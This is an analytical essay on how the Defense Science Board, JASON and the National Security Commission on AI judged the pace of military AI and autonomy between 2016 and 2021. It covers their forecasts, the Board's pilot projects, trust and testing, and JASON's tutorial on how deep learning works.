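# How US Advisory Panels Judged the Pace of Military AI: the Defense Science Board, JASON and the National Security Commission on AI

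## The three panels and the meaning of pace

Between 2016 and 2021, three panels of outside experts advised the United States government on artificial intelligence (AI) and the armed forces. The Defense Science Board, a scientific committee serving the Secretary of Defense, published a study of autonomous systems in June 2016. In January 2017, JASON, a group of independent scientists, assessed deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) and the prospects for general machine intelligence. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) delivered its final report in March 2021 and called for the military to be ready for AI by 2025. All three judged how fast the technology was advancing and how fast the military should adopt it. Enough time has passed to check much of what they wrote.

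### The advisers and their sponsors

The Defense Science Board was the oldest of the three. In the 1950s the Hoover Commission, an inquiry into the federal government led by former president Herbert Hoover, recommended a standing committee of scientists who would search new scientific knowledge for "radically new weapons systems". The Board first met on September 20, 1956. Sixty years later, by its own account, it had forty-eight seats with terms of one to four years, and seven more for the chairs of other advisory committees. It was legally a federal advisory committee, which meant that it advised the government under statutory rules on meetings, membership and records, and had no power to carry out its advice. Under the *DSB Charter*, the Board worked on specific tasks from the Department of Defense rather than choosing its own subjects, and it assembled a temporary group of members and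 other experts for each task.

In November 2014 Frank Kendall, the under secretary of defense who oversaw weapons buying, asked the Defense Science Board to study autonomy. According to the resulting *Summer Study on Autonomy* (Defense Science Board, 2016), he wanted to know which "science, engineering, and policy problems" stood in the way of greater operational use. Because that request more or less took the value of autonomy for granted, the study was always likely to conclude that the Pentagon should move faster.

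On January 29, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved a merger of the Board with the younger Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, announced the merger in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), which blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delays. A Federal Register notice that February, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), said the department would terminate both old boards once the new one existed. The charter of the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, filed on February 25, 2026, allows up to forty members and lapses after two years unless the department renews it. Like the old Board, the new one works on tasks that senior officials set. For May 2026 it scheduled three closed days on the status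 of a missile test site in the Pacific, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). The merger followed cuts to research funding, which Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) said could hinder the innovation the merger was meant to speed up.

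JASON is a group of scholars who take on studies for a government sponsor, while a contractor handles their meetings, travel, security and accounts. American scientists formed it around 1960, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, to involve a new generation of researchers in defense problems. In 2016 the contractor was the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and the sponsor was the assistant secretary of defense for research and engineering. The assistant secretary's office wrote in its statement of work, reprinted in JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), that existing robots coped in narrow, well-specified settings but faltered in the open and uncertain ones that matter in war. The office concluded that the department "must develop the science base for general machine intelligence".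 It asked JASON whether the necessary breakthroughs had arrived, and JASON answered that, for the most part, they had not.

Under the terms of that study, JASON looked at unclassified basic research and heard mostly from academics. Nobody briefed its members on weapons programs under development. They were well placed to judge the state of the science, but not how quickly the Pentagon was turning it into equipment.

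Two years later, in April 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) reported that the Defense Department had decided not to renew its support for JASON. The decision became public when a congressman raised it at a House hearing. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported that the department had not ruled out using the group again. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, then gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract for three JASON studies, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23*. The following January, Defense Daily reported an extension of up to a year. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to restore its old arrangement, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Renews JASON Contract*.

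It evidently succeeded, since by 2026 a Pentagon office was again in charge of the contract. In May of that year the office sought an organization to manage the group, then about seventy scholars, once MITRE's contract expired on August 27. The listing, HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, shows that the Pentagon meant to keep JASON going, but not who has managed it since August.

Congress created NSCAI as a temporary commission in August 2018, in the annual law that authorizes defense spending. Members of Congress chose twelve of its fifteen commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission was to recommend how the United States should advance AI to meet its national security needs, a remit that covered research funding, education and competition with China as well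 as the armed forces. It delivered its final report on March 1, 2021 and closed that October, as Congress had scheduled. Schmidt then founded a private organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the work, and the commission's former executive director led it.

The "Third Offset Strategy" was behind the first two studies. An offset, in Pentagon usage, is a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength in numbers or position. Nuclear weapons were the first and precision-guided munitions the second. Officials looked to AI and autonomy for the third. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third offset in the same month that Kendall ordered the Board's study. By 2016, when officials briefed JASON, the strategy had five elements: learning systems that react faster than people can, joint decision-making by humans and machines, technical aids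 for troops in combat, cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and networked autonomous weapons that can operate under cyber and electronic attack. JASON observed that none of the five depended on machines with general intelligence, although its sponsor had asked for a science of such machines.

### What each panel could have known

Panels stop gathering evidence some time before their reports are published, and because AI changes quickly, that gap can matter a good deal. The timeline below sets the panels' work beside four landmarks in AI: AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go; the transformer, the network design underlying modern language models; GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020; and ChatGPT, which brought such models to the general public.

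| Date | The panels | AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Kendall orders the Board's study | |
| February–July 2015 | Outside speakers brief the Board in six sessions | |
| August 2015 | The Board stops gathering information | |
| October 2015 | | AlphaGo beats the European champion, Fan Hui, in private |
| March 2016 | | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players |
| June 2016 | The Board publishes; JASON hears its first briefings | |
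| July 2016 | JASON hears its last briefings | |
| January 2017 | JASON publishes | |
| June 2017 | | Google researchers publish the transformer |
| August 2018 | Congress creates NSCAI | |
| May 2020 | | OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3 |
| March 2021 | NSCAI delivers its final report | |
| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2025 | Year of NSCAI's readiness target | |

The Defense Science Board's study fits least easily into this sequence. The Board held its briefings in the first seven months of 2015 and had largely finished collecting evidence before AlphaGo beat any professional player. But the study appeared three months after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, so a reader in the summer of 2016 could easily have taken it for a response to that match. The Board still cited a bank's market survey from December 2015 and checked some of its web sources as late as June 2016.

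JASON worked faster, with three days of briefings and publication about six months after the last of them. Its members knew about AlphaGo and discussed it. The transformer was published five months after JASON's report, so neither of the early panels had seen a language model of the kind that now dominates the field. NSCAI had, since GPT-3 was nine months old when the commission reported, although ChatGPT was still twenty-one months away. Judging any of these panels fairly requires considering both whether events bore out its expectations and whether the evidence at its cut-off gave it reason to expect anything else.

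### Autonomy and general intelligence

The panels used their main terms differently. For the Defense Science Board, autonomy "results from delegation of a decision" to software that may act within specific boundaries. The software must be able to devise different courses of action and choose among them to achieve a goal. A system that follows fixed rules without deviation is automated. A sea mine that explodes on contact is automated, while one that could tell a warship from a fishing boat and decide which to attack, within an area set by a commander, would have some autonomy. The Board imagined mines of roughly this kind, and added that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense.

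JASON complained that the word "autonomy" conflates freedom of will, meaning the ability to set one's own goals, with the more prosaic ability to follow rules, possibly complicated ones, in response to sensor data, as in the word "automatic". JASON feared that talk of "autonomous weapons" would lead the public to imagine machines with free will when the Pentagon had only machines that followed rules. The worry was reasonable, but the Defense Science Board's definition requires more than rule-following and much less than free will. Under it, the machine chooses how to achieve goals that people set, within limits that people also set. This sense is the useful one for weapons because it describes the decisions a commander actually delegates.

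JASON borrowed its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Wikipedia: the ability to "perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Ordinary AI serves particular tasks. The definition is hard to use for measuring progress because, taken literally, it excludes a machine that fails at a single task, however many others it can do. JASON saw part of this difficulty and noted that each success of AI shifted the boundary between existing AI and the AGI that people still hoped for. In 1997 a newspaper could treat victory at Go as a sign of real intelligence in a machine. After a machine won, JASON attributed the victory to neural networks, massive search and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), with no breakthrough in general cognition.

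### Two kinds of pace

The Defense Science Board wrote that speed matters "in two distinct dimensions". The first was the speed of decisions in battle, where software might let American forces act before an opponent could respond. The second was the speed at which the Pentagon supplied its forces with autonomous systems. Only the second is a pace of change. It is best called adoption pace, meaning how fast a military buys, tests, fields and learns to use new abilities. The Board treated technical pace, which is how fast AI systems gain those abilities, mainly as an outside development driven by commercial markets.

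Technical pace and adoption pace can differ. The Board found that most of the military's unmanned vehicles still depended on a remote human operator and that progress beyond this had been slow, while commercial firms were delivering new capabilities much more quickly. Technical pace depends on researchers, computer chips and data, while adoption pace depends on budgets, training, doctrine, and test and evaluation, the military's process for showing that a system works before and after it enters service. Each also has to be measured with different evidence, since a benchmark record doesn't show whether an army has working equipment, and an audit of a late program shows little about what the best AI systems can do. A panel could therefore judge one pace correctly and the other wrongly.

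### Forecasts, targets and urgency claims

Official reports easily shift from prediction to recommendation, and one sentence from each panel shows the difference between the two.

JASON wrote that pursuing self-driving ground vehicles for military use "will require at least a decade of challenging work". This is a forecast, so events can show it to be wrong. Counting from January 2017, the decade ends in January 2027. If an army had put dependable driverless trucks into general service in 2022, JASON would have been mistaken. A longer wait would not disprove the forecast, because "at least" sets only a minimum.

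NSCAI's best-known sentence set a target rather than making a forecast. It said the armed forces should be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the people, data, computing and procedures for wide use of AI in place. If the Pentagon was not ready by the end of 2025, it would have missed the target, but that alone would not prove a forecast wrong. The fault might lie with the officials who were supposed to act, with Congress for withholding money, or with the commission for choosing a date that no large bureaucracy could meet. The target did, however, rest on the assumption that AI would be useful enough by 2025 to justify the effort, and that assumption can be checked.

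The Board's co-chairs wrote that the Defense Department "must take immediate action to accelerate its exploitation of autonomy". This is an urgency claim, a call to act now with no date or measure by which anyone could later check it. No event could prove it false, though one can still ask whether the advice was wise or the reasons for it were good.

The Board came closer to forecasting in a table that sorted abilities into those already available, those "likely available near term" and those that "may be available long term". It did not say how many years either term covered, but the order can still be tested. If a long-term ability arrived before the near-term ones, that would count against the Board's understanding of the technology.

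## The Defense Science Board's 2016 judgment on autonomy

The Defense Science Board formed its view of autonomy through briefings and discussion. The study's members heard officials, officers, engineers and academics describe a sample of defense programs, along with commercial and foreign work. They then worked out their conclusions together and issued one report. They did not survey experts, attach probabilities to their expectations or print any dissent. Many of the findings are introduced only by the words "the study concluded". A short section headed "Study approach" lists questions the members had struggled with, such as how to test a system that changes itself with each use, but it doesn't explain how they went about answering them.

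This method works well for some purposes, such as finding where procedures get stuck, because people who have spent their careers buying, building or commanding military equipment know where that happens. It is less suited to judging how fast a technology will advance, because a reader can't tell whether the members were nearly certain or barely persuaded, or how much they disagreed.

### The case for moving faster

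The Board began its argument with commercial uses of autonomy. By its figures, Japanese and American companies invested more than $2 billion in autonomous systems in 2014. The payment-card industry was screening more than 1,200 transactions a second and spotting fraud within 10 milliseconds. Mining companies ran excavators and haul trucks that could detect obstacles, and Amazon had bought the maker of its warehouse robots. The Board pointed out that software with a limited purpose was already valuable without general intelligence.

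The Board found that anyone could buy a quadcopter with autonomous flight control for $400 on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. It was advertised as able to carry a kilogram for 18 minutes. China's Haiyan, an underwater vehicle, could travel 1,000 kilometers and stay at sea for 30 days. Ninety countries operated unmanned aircraft. The Board saw a warning in recent cyber and electronic warfare, where the United States had concentrated on attack, neglected its own defenses and ended up spending large sums on patches.

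Meanwhile, the Pentagon was moving slowly. Its more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of its fleet, still relied mostly on remote pilots. Its buying process went in sequence from requirement to design to test, so it might discover a conflict with policy or tactics only after the purchase. The Board concluded that the department had to speed up to gain the benefits of autonomy and stay ahead of opponents. Frank Kendall, who had ordered the study, agreed. The Pentagon released it to the public in August 2016 with a covering memo in which Kendall warned that adversaries were developing autonomous systems "at a rapid rate", Inside Defense reported.

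The weakness of this argument is that commercial success might not carry over to war, and the Board gave three reasons why. An army can't arrange the terrain to suit its robots the way a company can arrange a warehouse. A company can also leave the hard parts of a job to people, which may be impossible under fire. And companies seldom face an intelligent opponent who is trying to make the machine fail. Commercial progress was therefore good evidence that the components were improving, but much weaker evidence that they would work in combat.

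There is also some tension between saying that everyone can buy a technology and saying that it will preserve an American advantage. A senior defense official partly conceded this in an interview with NDU Press (2017), the National Defense University's publisher. The official credited the Board with the idea of adding AI and autonomy to American "battle networks", the linked sensors, commanders and weapons of a modern force, but did not expect the advantage from a single round of innovation to last for decades.

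The Board concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value. Its co-chairs, Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, admitted in their cover memo that this was "difficult to quantify", and the study doesn't try. It gives no threshold and no figure that had risen sharply in the previous few years. The phrase caught on anyway, and Inside Defense used it in the headline *Defense Science Board Sees Tipping Point Autonomous Technology* (2016).

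### What the Board expected machines to do

The Board was most specific about the technology in its table of available, near-term and long-term abilities. The study team also sorted these by function: Sense, Think/Decide, Act, and Team, which covers working with people and with other machines. The version below is slightly shortened.

| | Available today (2016) | Likely near term | Possible long term |
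|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Sensing across the full spectrum; object recognition | Human senses such as sight and smell; perception combined with motor skills | High-fidelity touch; scene understanding |
| Think/Decide | High-volume computing; rule-based decisions on specific tasks; learning from training data; sentiment analysis | Anomaly recognition; generating and discarding options; culturally informed reasoning about values; transparent decision logic; learning by doing and watching | Defining goals; abstraction; skills transfer; inference; empathy; general-purpose reasoning; judgment and intuition |
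| Act | Route-finding; strength and endurance | Obstacle avoidance; agility and dexterity | Navigation in dense, changing surroundings; control of joints with many degrees of freedom |
| Team | Rule-based coordination of several platforms; high-volume data transfer | Machines that people can observe and direct; provably correct emergent behavior; trust calibration under defined conditions; natural language processing | Shared mental models; mutual predictability; understanding intent; fully adaptive coordination |

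The columns have no dates, and they also combine how soon an ability would arrive with how confident the Board was that it would. The Board wrote only that long-term abilities "may" become available, so it would not have been wrong if one never arrived. It also did not say whether "available" meant working in a laboratory, on sale or fit for combat. The distinction matters for obstacle avoidance, which the table puts in the near term even though the Board wrote elsewhere that the military's ground robots already used autonomy for navigation and avoiding obstacles, and for little else.

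The table lists natural language processing, the handling of ordinary speech and text by computers, in the near-term column under Team. The Board saw it mainly as a better way to give orders. Its members complained that pointing and clicking slows people down in a crisis, and they imagined soldiers talking to a group of drones through an earpiece, much as phone owners talk to Apple's Siri. The Board put general-purpose reasoning under Think/Decide as a long-term capability, along with abstraction, inference and judgment. It thus expected machines to handle language long before they could reason broadly. The table did not account for the possibility that progress in language would bring broader reasoning with it, as it later did in large language models.

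The Board also put scene understanding and skills transfer in the long-term column. Object recognition, which it counted as already possible, lets a machine label a truck and a man, while scene understanding would let it tell that the man is changing the truck's tire. Skills transfer means applying what a system has learned on one task to a different one. Both would be especially useful to armed forces, since troops can't prepare a battlefield for their machines the way a company prepares a warehouse.

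Two near-term entries affect whether people would accept the machines: transparent decision logic, which lets people follow why a machine chose as it did, and trust calibration, which means people rely on a machine about as much as its performance deserves. The Board's optimism about transparency is hard to reconcile with its own remark that deep neural networks, among other methods, may reason along a "strikingly different path" from a human decision-maker.

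Other entries in the table are odder. The Board expected machines to reason about values, with an awareness of culture, before they could manage inference or abstraction. It is difficult to see how they could. The Board also placed "provably correct emergent behavior" in the near term. Emergent behavior is what a group of machines does collectively when each follows simple rules, like ants forming a raft. Yet the Board wrote in its chapter on swarms that such behavior was difficult to predict, and in its chapter on testing it called for research on how to test it at all. The table reads as if members contributed entries from their own fields and nobody fully reconciled them.

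The Board did repeat one technology forecast that gave dates. Citing the Boston Consulting Group, it said that cars able to drive themselves in limited circumstances, such as on freeways in good weather, would go on sale in 2016 and might be on the road in large numbers by 2017.

### Trust and testing

In explaining slow adoption, the Board put more weight on trust, and on the testing that should justify it, than on immature algorithms. Its members believed that the Pentagon could start ten useful projects immediately with technology that largely existed. But a commander who doubts a system will not use it. The Board wrote that without trust, the military would adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions that it could not otherwise perform.

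The Board distinguished a machine's trustworthiness, meaning that it is competent, reliable and hard to subvert, from the trust people place in it. Those people include designers, testers, lawmakers and the public as well as operators. The Board wanted trust to match trustworthiness, since people misuse a machine when they trust it too much or too little.

A machine may have different sensors from its human teammates and so work from different assumptions. It may fail to detect ice on its wings, false satellite positioning signals from an enemy transmitter, or conditions its designers never planned for. It may give no warning of its next action, offer no way to stop it, or keep no record of its reasons. People and machines may even have conflicting goals. The Board cited airliner accidents in the 1990s in which, for example, the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight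 computer was aborting the landing.

Testing should show how much to trust a system, but the Pentagon had designed its tests for equipment that stays the same. No tester can try every situation that an autonomous vehicle might meet. The Board proposed simulating thousands of cases, measuring performance statistically, and then using real equipment to check that the simulation was accurate at the extremes. Software that learns is even harder to test because its behavior changes with experience, and earlier results may no longer hold. Often there is no single correct answer to test against. An enemy could also "mis-train" the system by confronting it with misleading situations.

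The Pentagon's organization made this worse. It strictly separates developmental testing, done while engineers are still building a system, from operational testing, which checks whether the system works for its users. Software companies release a basic version early and test each addition with customers, and the Board thought the Pentagon's separation directly conflicted with that practice. It proposed testing throughout a system's life, beginning with logistics software, where experts can readily judge a delivery plan. It also suggested a recorder to store the machine's inputs and decisions, like an airliner's black box. A second processor could show operators the effect of a new function before it went live, as on the Navy's Aegis combat system. Each machine could come with a training history, like a soldier's service record, so that new teammates would know its experience.

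The diagnosis is plausible, but the Board supported it more with reasoning than with evidence. It cited no survey of operators and no count of programs that had stalled because of a lack of trust. Trust also depends partly on the state of the algorithms. Better tests can show that a machine lacks the abilities that would earn trust, but they can't add them, and the Board's own table puts some of these abilities, such as understanding intent and mutual predictability, in its long-term column.

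### The 26 recommendations

Eleven of the recommendations concern how the Pentagon works. The Board asked for better software engineering, protection against cyberattack, new methods of testing and simulation, and experiments that would bring engineers and troops together from the start. It wanted staff to spend time in commercial companies, and bonuses to keep those with scarce skills. It proposed a committee of senior officials to oversee the development and fielding of autonomous systems, modeled on an earlier one for stealth aircraft. The Board also wanted "immediate action" to counter adversaries' autonomous systems, including a standing team to play the enemy. It returned to that subject some years later in *Counter Autonomy*, the report of a dedicated task force.

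David and Nielsen called these reforms far more important, and more urgent, than any single program. But the eleven reforms have no prices or deadlines, so they were much harder to put into a budget than the ten pilot projects, which have both.

| Pilot project | Estimated cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Software agents that combine secret and public data to warn of cyberattacks | $50 million | 3 years |
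| Onboard processing of surveillance imagery | $80 million | 3 years |
| Rapid analysis of captured computers and phones | $20–30 million | 2–3 years |
| Automatic sharing of radio frequencies: prototypes for the services | $400 million | 5 years |
| Automatic sharing of radio frequencies: framework for a whole theater of war | $180 million | 3 years |
| Underwater vehicles that find and destroy sea mines | $60 million a year | 3 years |
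| Automated response to cyberattacks | $50 million a year | 2–3 years |
| Minefield of mobile underwater weapons | $60 million | 3 years |
| Team of ten or more drones supporting ground troops | $40 million | 3 years |
| Logistics planning that learns from past missions | $10 million | 2 years |
| Movable robotic warehouse | $30 million | 3 years |

The radio-frequency project takes up two rows because the Board proposed two parallel programs. The ten projects come to about $1.2 billion, roughly half of it for the two radio-frequency programs. The sum was modest, since the Pentagon was then spending almost $3 billion a year on unmanned aircraft alone. The Board had decided against proposing major new programs because budgets were tight.

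Some of the projects had testable performance goals. The imagery system was to include the target in its transmissions more than 90 percent of the time. A squad of no more than three was to recover, refuel and relaunch a drone in under 15 minutes. The Board wanted a limited demonstration of automated cyber response within one year and full operation within three. That schedule was very ambitious for a system that also needed lawyers to translate rules and authorities into a form software could use.

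The last five recommendations are "stretch problems", repeated competitions toward a military goal that the Board described as "hard-but-not-too-hard". The Board modeled them partly on the driverless-vehicle races held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, and credited those races with spurring investment in self-driving cars. Since the Board chose goals it thought reachable, the schedules give some idea of how fast it expected the technology to advance.

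DARPA would spend about $75 million over four years on the most ambitious of the five, a system to identify the causes of social movements around the world as they emerged and to estimate the effects of possible American responses. Existing programs had given seven days' warning of civil protests and three weeks' warning of disease outbreaks, but they relied on correlations. The Board wanted causal models that would show why unrest was growing and what might change its course.

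The proposed contest would have been a poor test of whether anyone had built such a system. To qualify, a system had to "predict" a historical event that the organizers had withheld from its training data, which the Board defined as including the real outcome among the likely ones it listed. In the prize round, on events still unfolding, judges would reward a clear and persuasive account of causes and a full list of possible futures, so a system could win even if its main prediction did not come true.

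The other four competitions had more concrete aims:

- **Cyber-resilient vehicles.** Six annual contests, at a cost of $60 million, would reward military vehicles that kept working through a cyberattack. Attacking is easier than defending, so prizes for resilience would be ten times larger than prizes for successful attacks.
- **Connected devices.** Over five years and for $80 million, competitors would learn to detect large-scale intrusions into networked cameras, thermostats and similar equipment by watching bulk internet traffic.
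- **Swarms.** The Army would hold annual games, at about $25 million a year, in which hundreds or thousands of cheap machines attacked or defended a target such as a fuel depot.
- **Air attack planning.** Planners needed 12 hours, and as many as 40 to 50 people in a large operation, to produce the master plan that matches aircraft to targets. The Air Force's research laboratory was to cut this to one hour, at about $25 million a year.

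The air-planning goal is the easiest to verify, but it has no final date because the Board proposed tests every 18 to 24 months until somebody succeeded. The Board also warned that faster software would not be enough unless the Air Force changed its staffing and workflow.

### The Board's earlier warning

In the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force had already found that the military was making too little use of proven abilities, such as automatic takeoff and landing and returning to base after losing contact. It also found that operators lacked trust in unmanned systems, and it asked for new testing methods. Systems already in service had bypassed formal testing because they were needed immediately for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. By making similar requests in 2016, the Board partly confirmed its own complaint about slow adoption.

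The 2012 task force focused more than the 2016 study on how people and machines divide their work. It urged the Pentagon to drop "levels of autonomy", scales that rank a machine by its independence, because a system may perform one function alone while a person controls another. The 2016 study widened the subject from unmanned vehicles to include software that makes plans, gives advice and defends networks, and it paid much more attention to commercial markets.

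The earlier report was blunter about failure. The task force wrote that current designs could be "brittle", breaking down when circumstances changed, and that more autonomous platforms had brought new kinds of failure, some of which had led to deaths from friendly fire. One of its sources was a study of the Patriot air-defense missile in the Iraq war. The 2016 study lacked this kind of evidence when it named trust as the main obstacle.

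### Catastrophic failure

In August 2016, the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* criticized the Board for not considering catastrophic failure "in any depth". The criticism is fair, although the Board said a good deal about safety. Its members expected something to go wrong "sooner or later" and wanted people or other machines to be able to correct or stop a system when that happened. They asked for independent teams to look for weaknesses at every stage of design. They also summarized the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which required stricter review and "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force but did not ban lethal autonomous weapons.

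In its study, the Board mentioned "high-regret" outcomes several times but never traced one from its cause to its consequences. It imagined software controlling a rapid exchange of cyber weapons but did not examine how such an exchange might escalate. One of its opening questions was whether saving American lives might make the country less reluctant to pursue its aims by force, but it never answered this question. When prominent scientists warned about autonomous weapons, the Board worried mainly about a public backlash and recommended that each program have a communications plan.

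Other readers noticed the same gap. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, praised the study in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* but observed that it made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations. Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War* identified the underwater minefield as the only recommendation that specifically involved a machine making a deadly decision. In C4ISRNET's *DoD Releases Autonomy Study* (2016), the strategist Peter Singer, who had briefed the Board, said such systems would probably appear first where there were few civilians, as in hunting submarines.

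The minefield shows how hard the Board's safety principles would be to apply. A very large unmanned submarine would release smaller armed vehicles, which would compare the sounds and radio signals of passing ships with a database and attack those they identified as hostile. The experiment would use dummy charges. But a covert minefield has to limit its communications. In one version of the plan, only the large submarine would receive the order to begin, and the weapons would be active from the moment of release, which would make them difficult or impossible to recall after a mistake. The month the study came out, General Paul Selva, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, told an audience that the Pentagon would not build tools that "absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence", according to C4ISRNET's *No Terminators but Autonomous Systems Vital to DoD Future* (2016).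 The Board did not address whether a commander who lays such a minefield has made that decision or delegated it to the mines.

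## JASON's 2017 assessment of deep learning and general AI

The Defense Science Board had asked how the Pentagon could use autonomy sooner, while JASON's sponsor asked the more basic question of whether science was close to achieving general intelligence in machines. JASON saw only unclassified basic research. It wrote for readers with technical training but no computer science, so much of its report is a tutorial on neural networks, with an appendix that derives the main training algorithm.

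Like the Board, JASON did not survey experts or attach probabilities to its expectations. It offered a list of stagnating research fields as its "collective (if subjective) judgment" and accepted that others might dispute any item on it. But JASON supported many of its technical claims with published papers and gave figures for network size, error rates and energy use. Outsiders can check those claims and figures far more easily than the Board's table of near-term and long-term abilities.

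### The sponsor's four questions

The statement of work included four questions that JASON called "yes/no." JASON answered the first, and half of the third, with a clear no.

| What the sponsor asked | How JASON answered |
|---|---|
| Do the breakthroughs exist for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way, from varied sources and in a form they can reason with? | "Generally speaking, no." Progress had been enormous, but it came one domain at a time. |
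| Can researchers create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and problem-solving in large, uncertain, open settings? | Deep learning worked in some partly known, open settings, most notably for self-driving vehicles in cities. General intelligence had nothing to do with it. |
| Does the neuroscience of social behavior tell engineers enough to (a) design systems that users trust and (b) let systems represent users' goals, plans and perspectives? | (a) No. (b) There was "considerable potential", subject to JASON's doubts about reliability. |
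| Can people trust AI agents to perform correctly, and can anyone verify that they will? | Methods of verification were immature, and the Pentagon could help to develop them. |

The sponsor had asked, in effect, whether machines could plan in an uncertain world, and a car that copes with city traffic does some of that. In its second answer, JASON accepted the car's performance but denied that it came from general intelligence. That distinction matters only if the methods behind the car will stay limited to tasks like driving, which JASON believed but could not show.

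### How the networks learn

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs (x) by adjustable weights (w) and adds the results to a constant (b), giving z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. It then applies a nonlinear function to z, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear calculation, which cannot determine whether exactly one of two statements is true.

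Training begins with random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output (a) with the correct answer (y), and measures the error, for instance as E = ½(y − a)². It then adjusts each weight w slightly to reduce the error, changing it by −η × ∂E/∂w, where η is a small number called the learning rate. An algorithm called back-propagation makes this practical by working backward from the last layer and reusing each layer's results for the one before it. After many passes through a large set of examples, the weights stop changing much.

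JASON pointed out that researchers had all of this by the 1980s. They lacked large amounts of labeled data and hardware fast enough to use it. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw images, suited the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, and the approach spread quickly after a network trained on them won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition. JASON reported that computers' error rate in describing images fell from 25 percent in 2011 to about 3 percent in 2015, compared with roughly 5 percent for people. JASON called the task captioning, but the figures seem to come from the ImageNet contest, where a program only has to pick the right label. Google's error rate for recognizing single spoken words fell from 23 to 8 percent in two years.

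JASON described the beliefs of deep learning practitioners, half-admiringly, as a "dogma". Practitioners used very deep networks and fed them plain lists of numbers. They preferred to let the network learn everything from data, including aerodynamics if they were building an autopilot. They also believed that an approximate answer was good enough and that nobody needed to know why a working system worked, and JASON's doubts about military use start from this last belief.

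### Why JASON saw no revolution in general intelligence

JASON thought AI was in the middle of a revolution but found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". Its main evidence was the history of games. People had regarded chess as a test of subtle strategy, yet in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with modest chess knowledge and an enormous amount of fast searching. JASON saw AlphaGo's victory the same way, as a machine succeeding by other means at a task that had seemed to require human thought.

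This history shows that winning at Go is poor evidence of general intelligence, but the methods behind the win may still lead to more general systems. JASON itself described a Google DeepMind program that learned dozens of old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, and played about half of them better than people. The program learned each game separately, so it was not generally intelligent either, but its designers did not have to invent a new method for each game. "One domain at a time" therefore describes it less accurately than it described Deep Blue.

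JASON's idea of AGI also combined the broad ability in its borrowed definition with the separate capacity to form and sustain long-term goals of one's own. A machine might be able to do nearly any intellectual work on request without having any goals, and even a simple program can pursue a goal persistently. Because JASON treated the two as inseparable, it could take the absence of self-directed machines as a sign that broad ability was also far away.

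JASON hedged its assessment. It found that AI's successes kept moving the boundary with AGI, and it admitted that there was no "clear, bright line" between what computer vision could already do and what might require general intelligence. Its example was a photograph of people in a public place. Software could trace the outline of one person, reconstruct the pose of a second, and recognize that a third was playing the accordion. But it could not discuss whether the second person would put money in the accordionist's tip bag, which would require some grasp of buskers, money and generosity. Yet JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that a large enough collection of data on human activities would let a deep learning system discuss the question plausibly.

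This concession deserved more attention than JASON gave it. If more data could give the existing technique general abilities, the lack of a separate breakthrough in AGI was weak evidence about how far off those abilities were. JASON also explained, in one paragraph of a section on coping with small data sets, how to train a network on sentences by having it predict each next word. It noted that the network's internal state could then help to translate a sentence or answer questions about it. Large language models later used the same training task on a vastly greater scale.

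### The "ilities" and the panda

JASON's case for caution about military use, which did not depend on AGI, concerned the engineering qualities it called the "ilities": reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability, the ability to debug and improve a system, and resistance to attack. Deep learning was weak on all of these, and JASON argued that the weakness might be intrinsic.

The trouble with a neural network lies in the millions or billions of weights that emerge from training. Programmers can write the code that runs the network to the usual professional standards if they make the effort, but the weights depend on the training examples, their order and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree on unusual inputs. Nobody can work out from the weights how a network reaches its answers. JASON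 concluded that the network's response to all possible inputs was unknowable.

The geometry of image data adds to the difficulty. A color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, so it is one point in a space of three million dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Recognizable pictures lie on thin surfaces with complex folds, and the network has to learn where the surface for one animal ends and the surface for another begins. JASON thought the common picture of this task, drawing a line around a patch on a map, was badly misleading.

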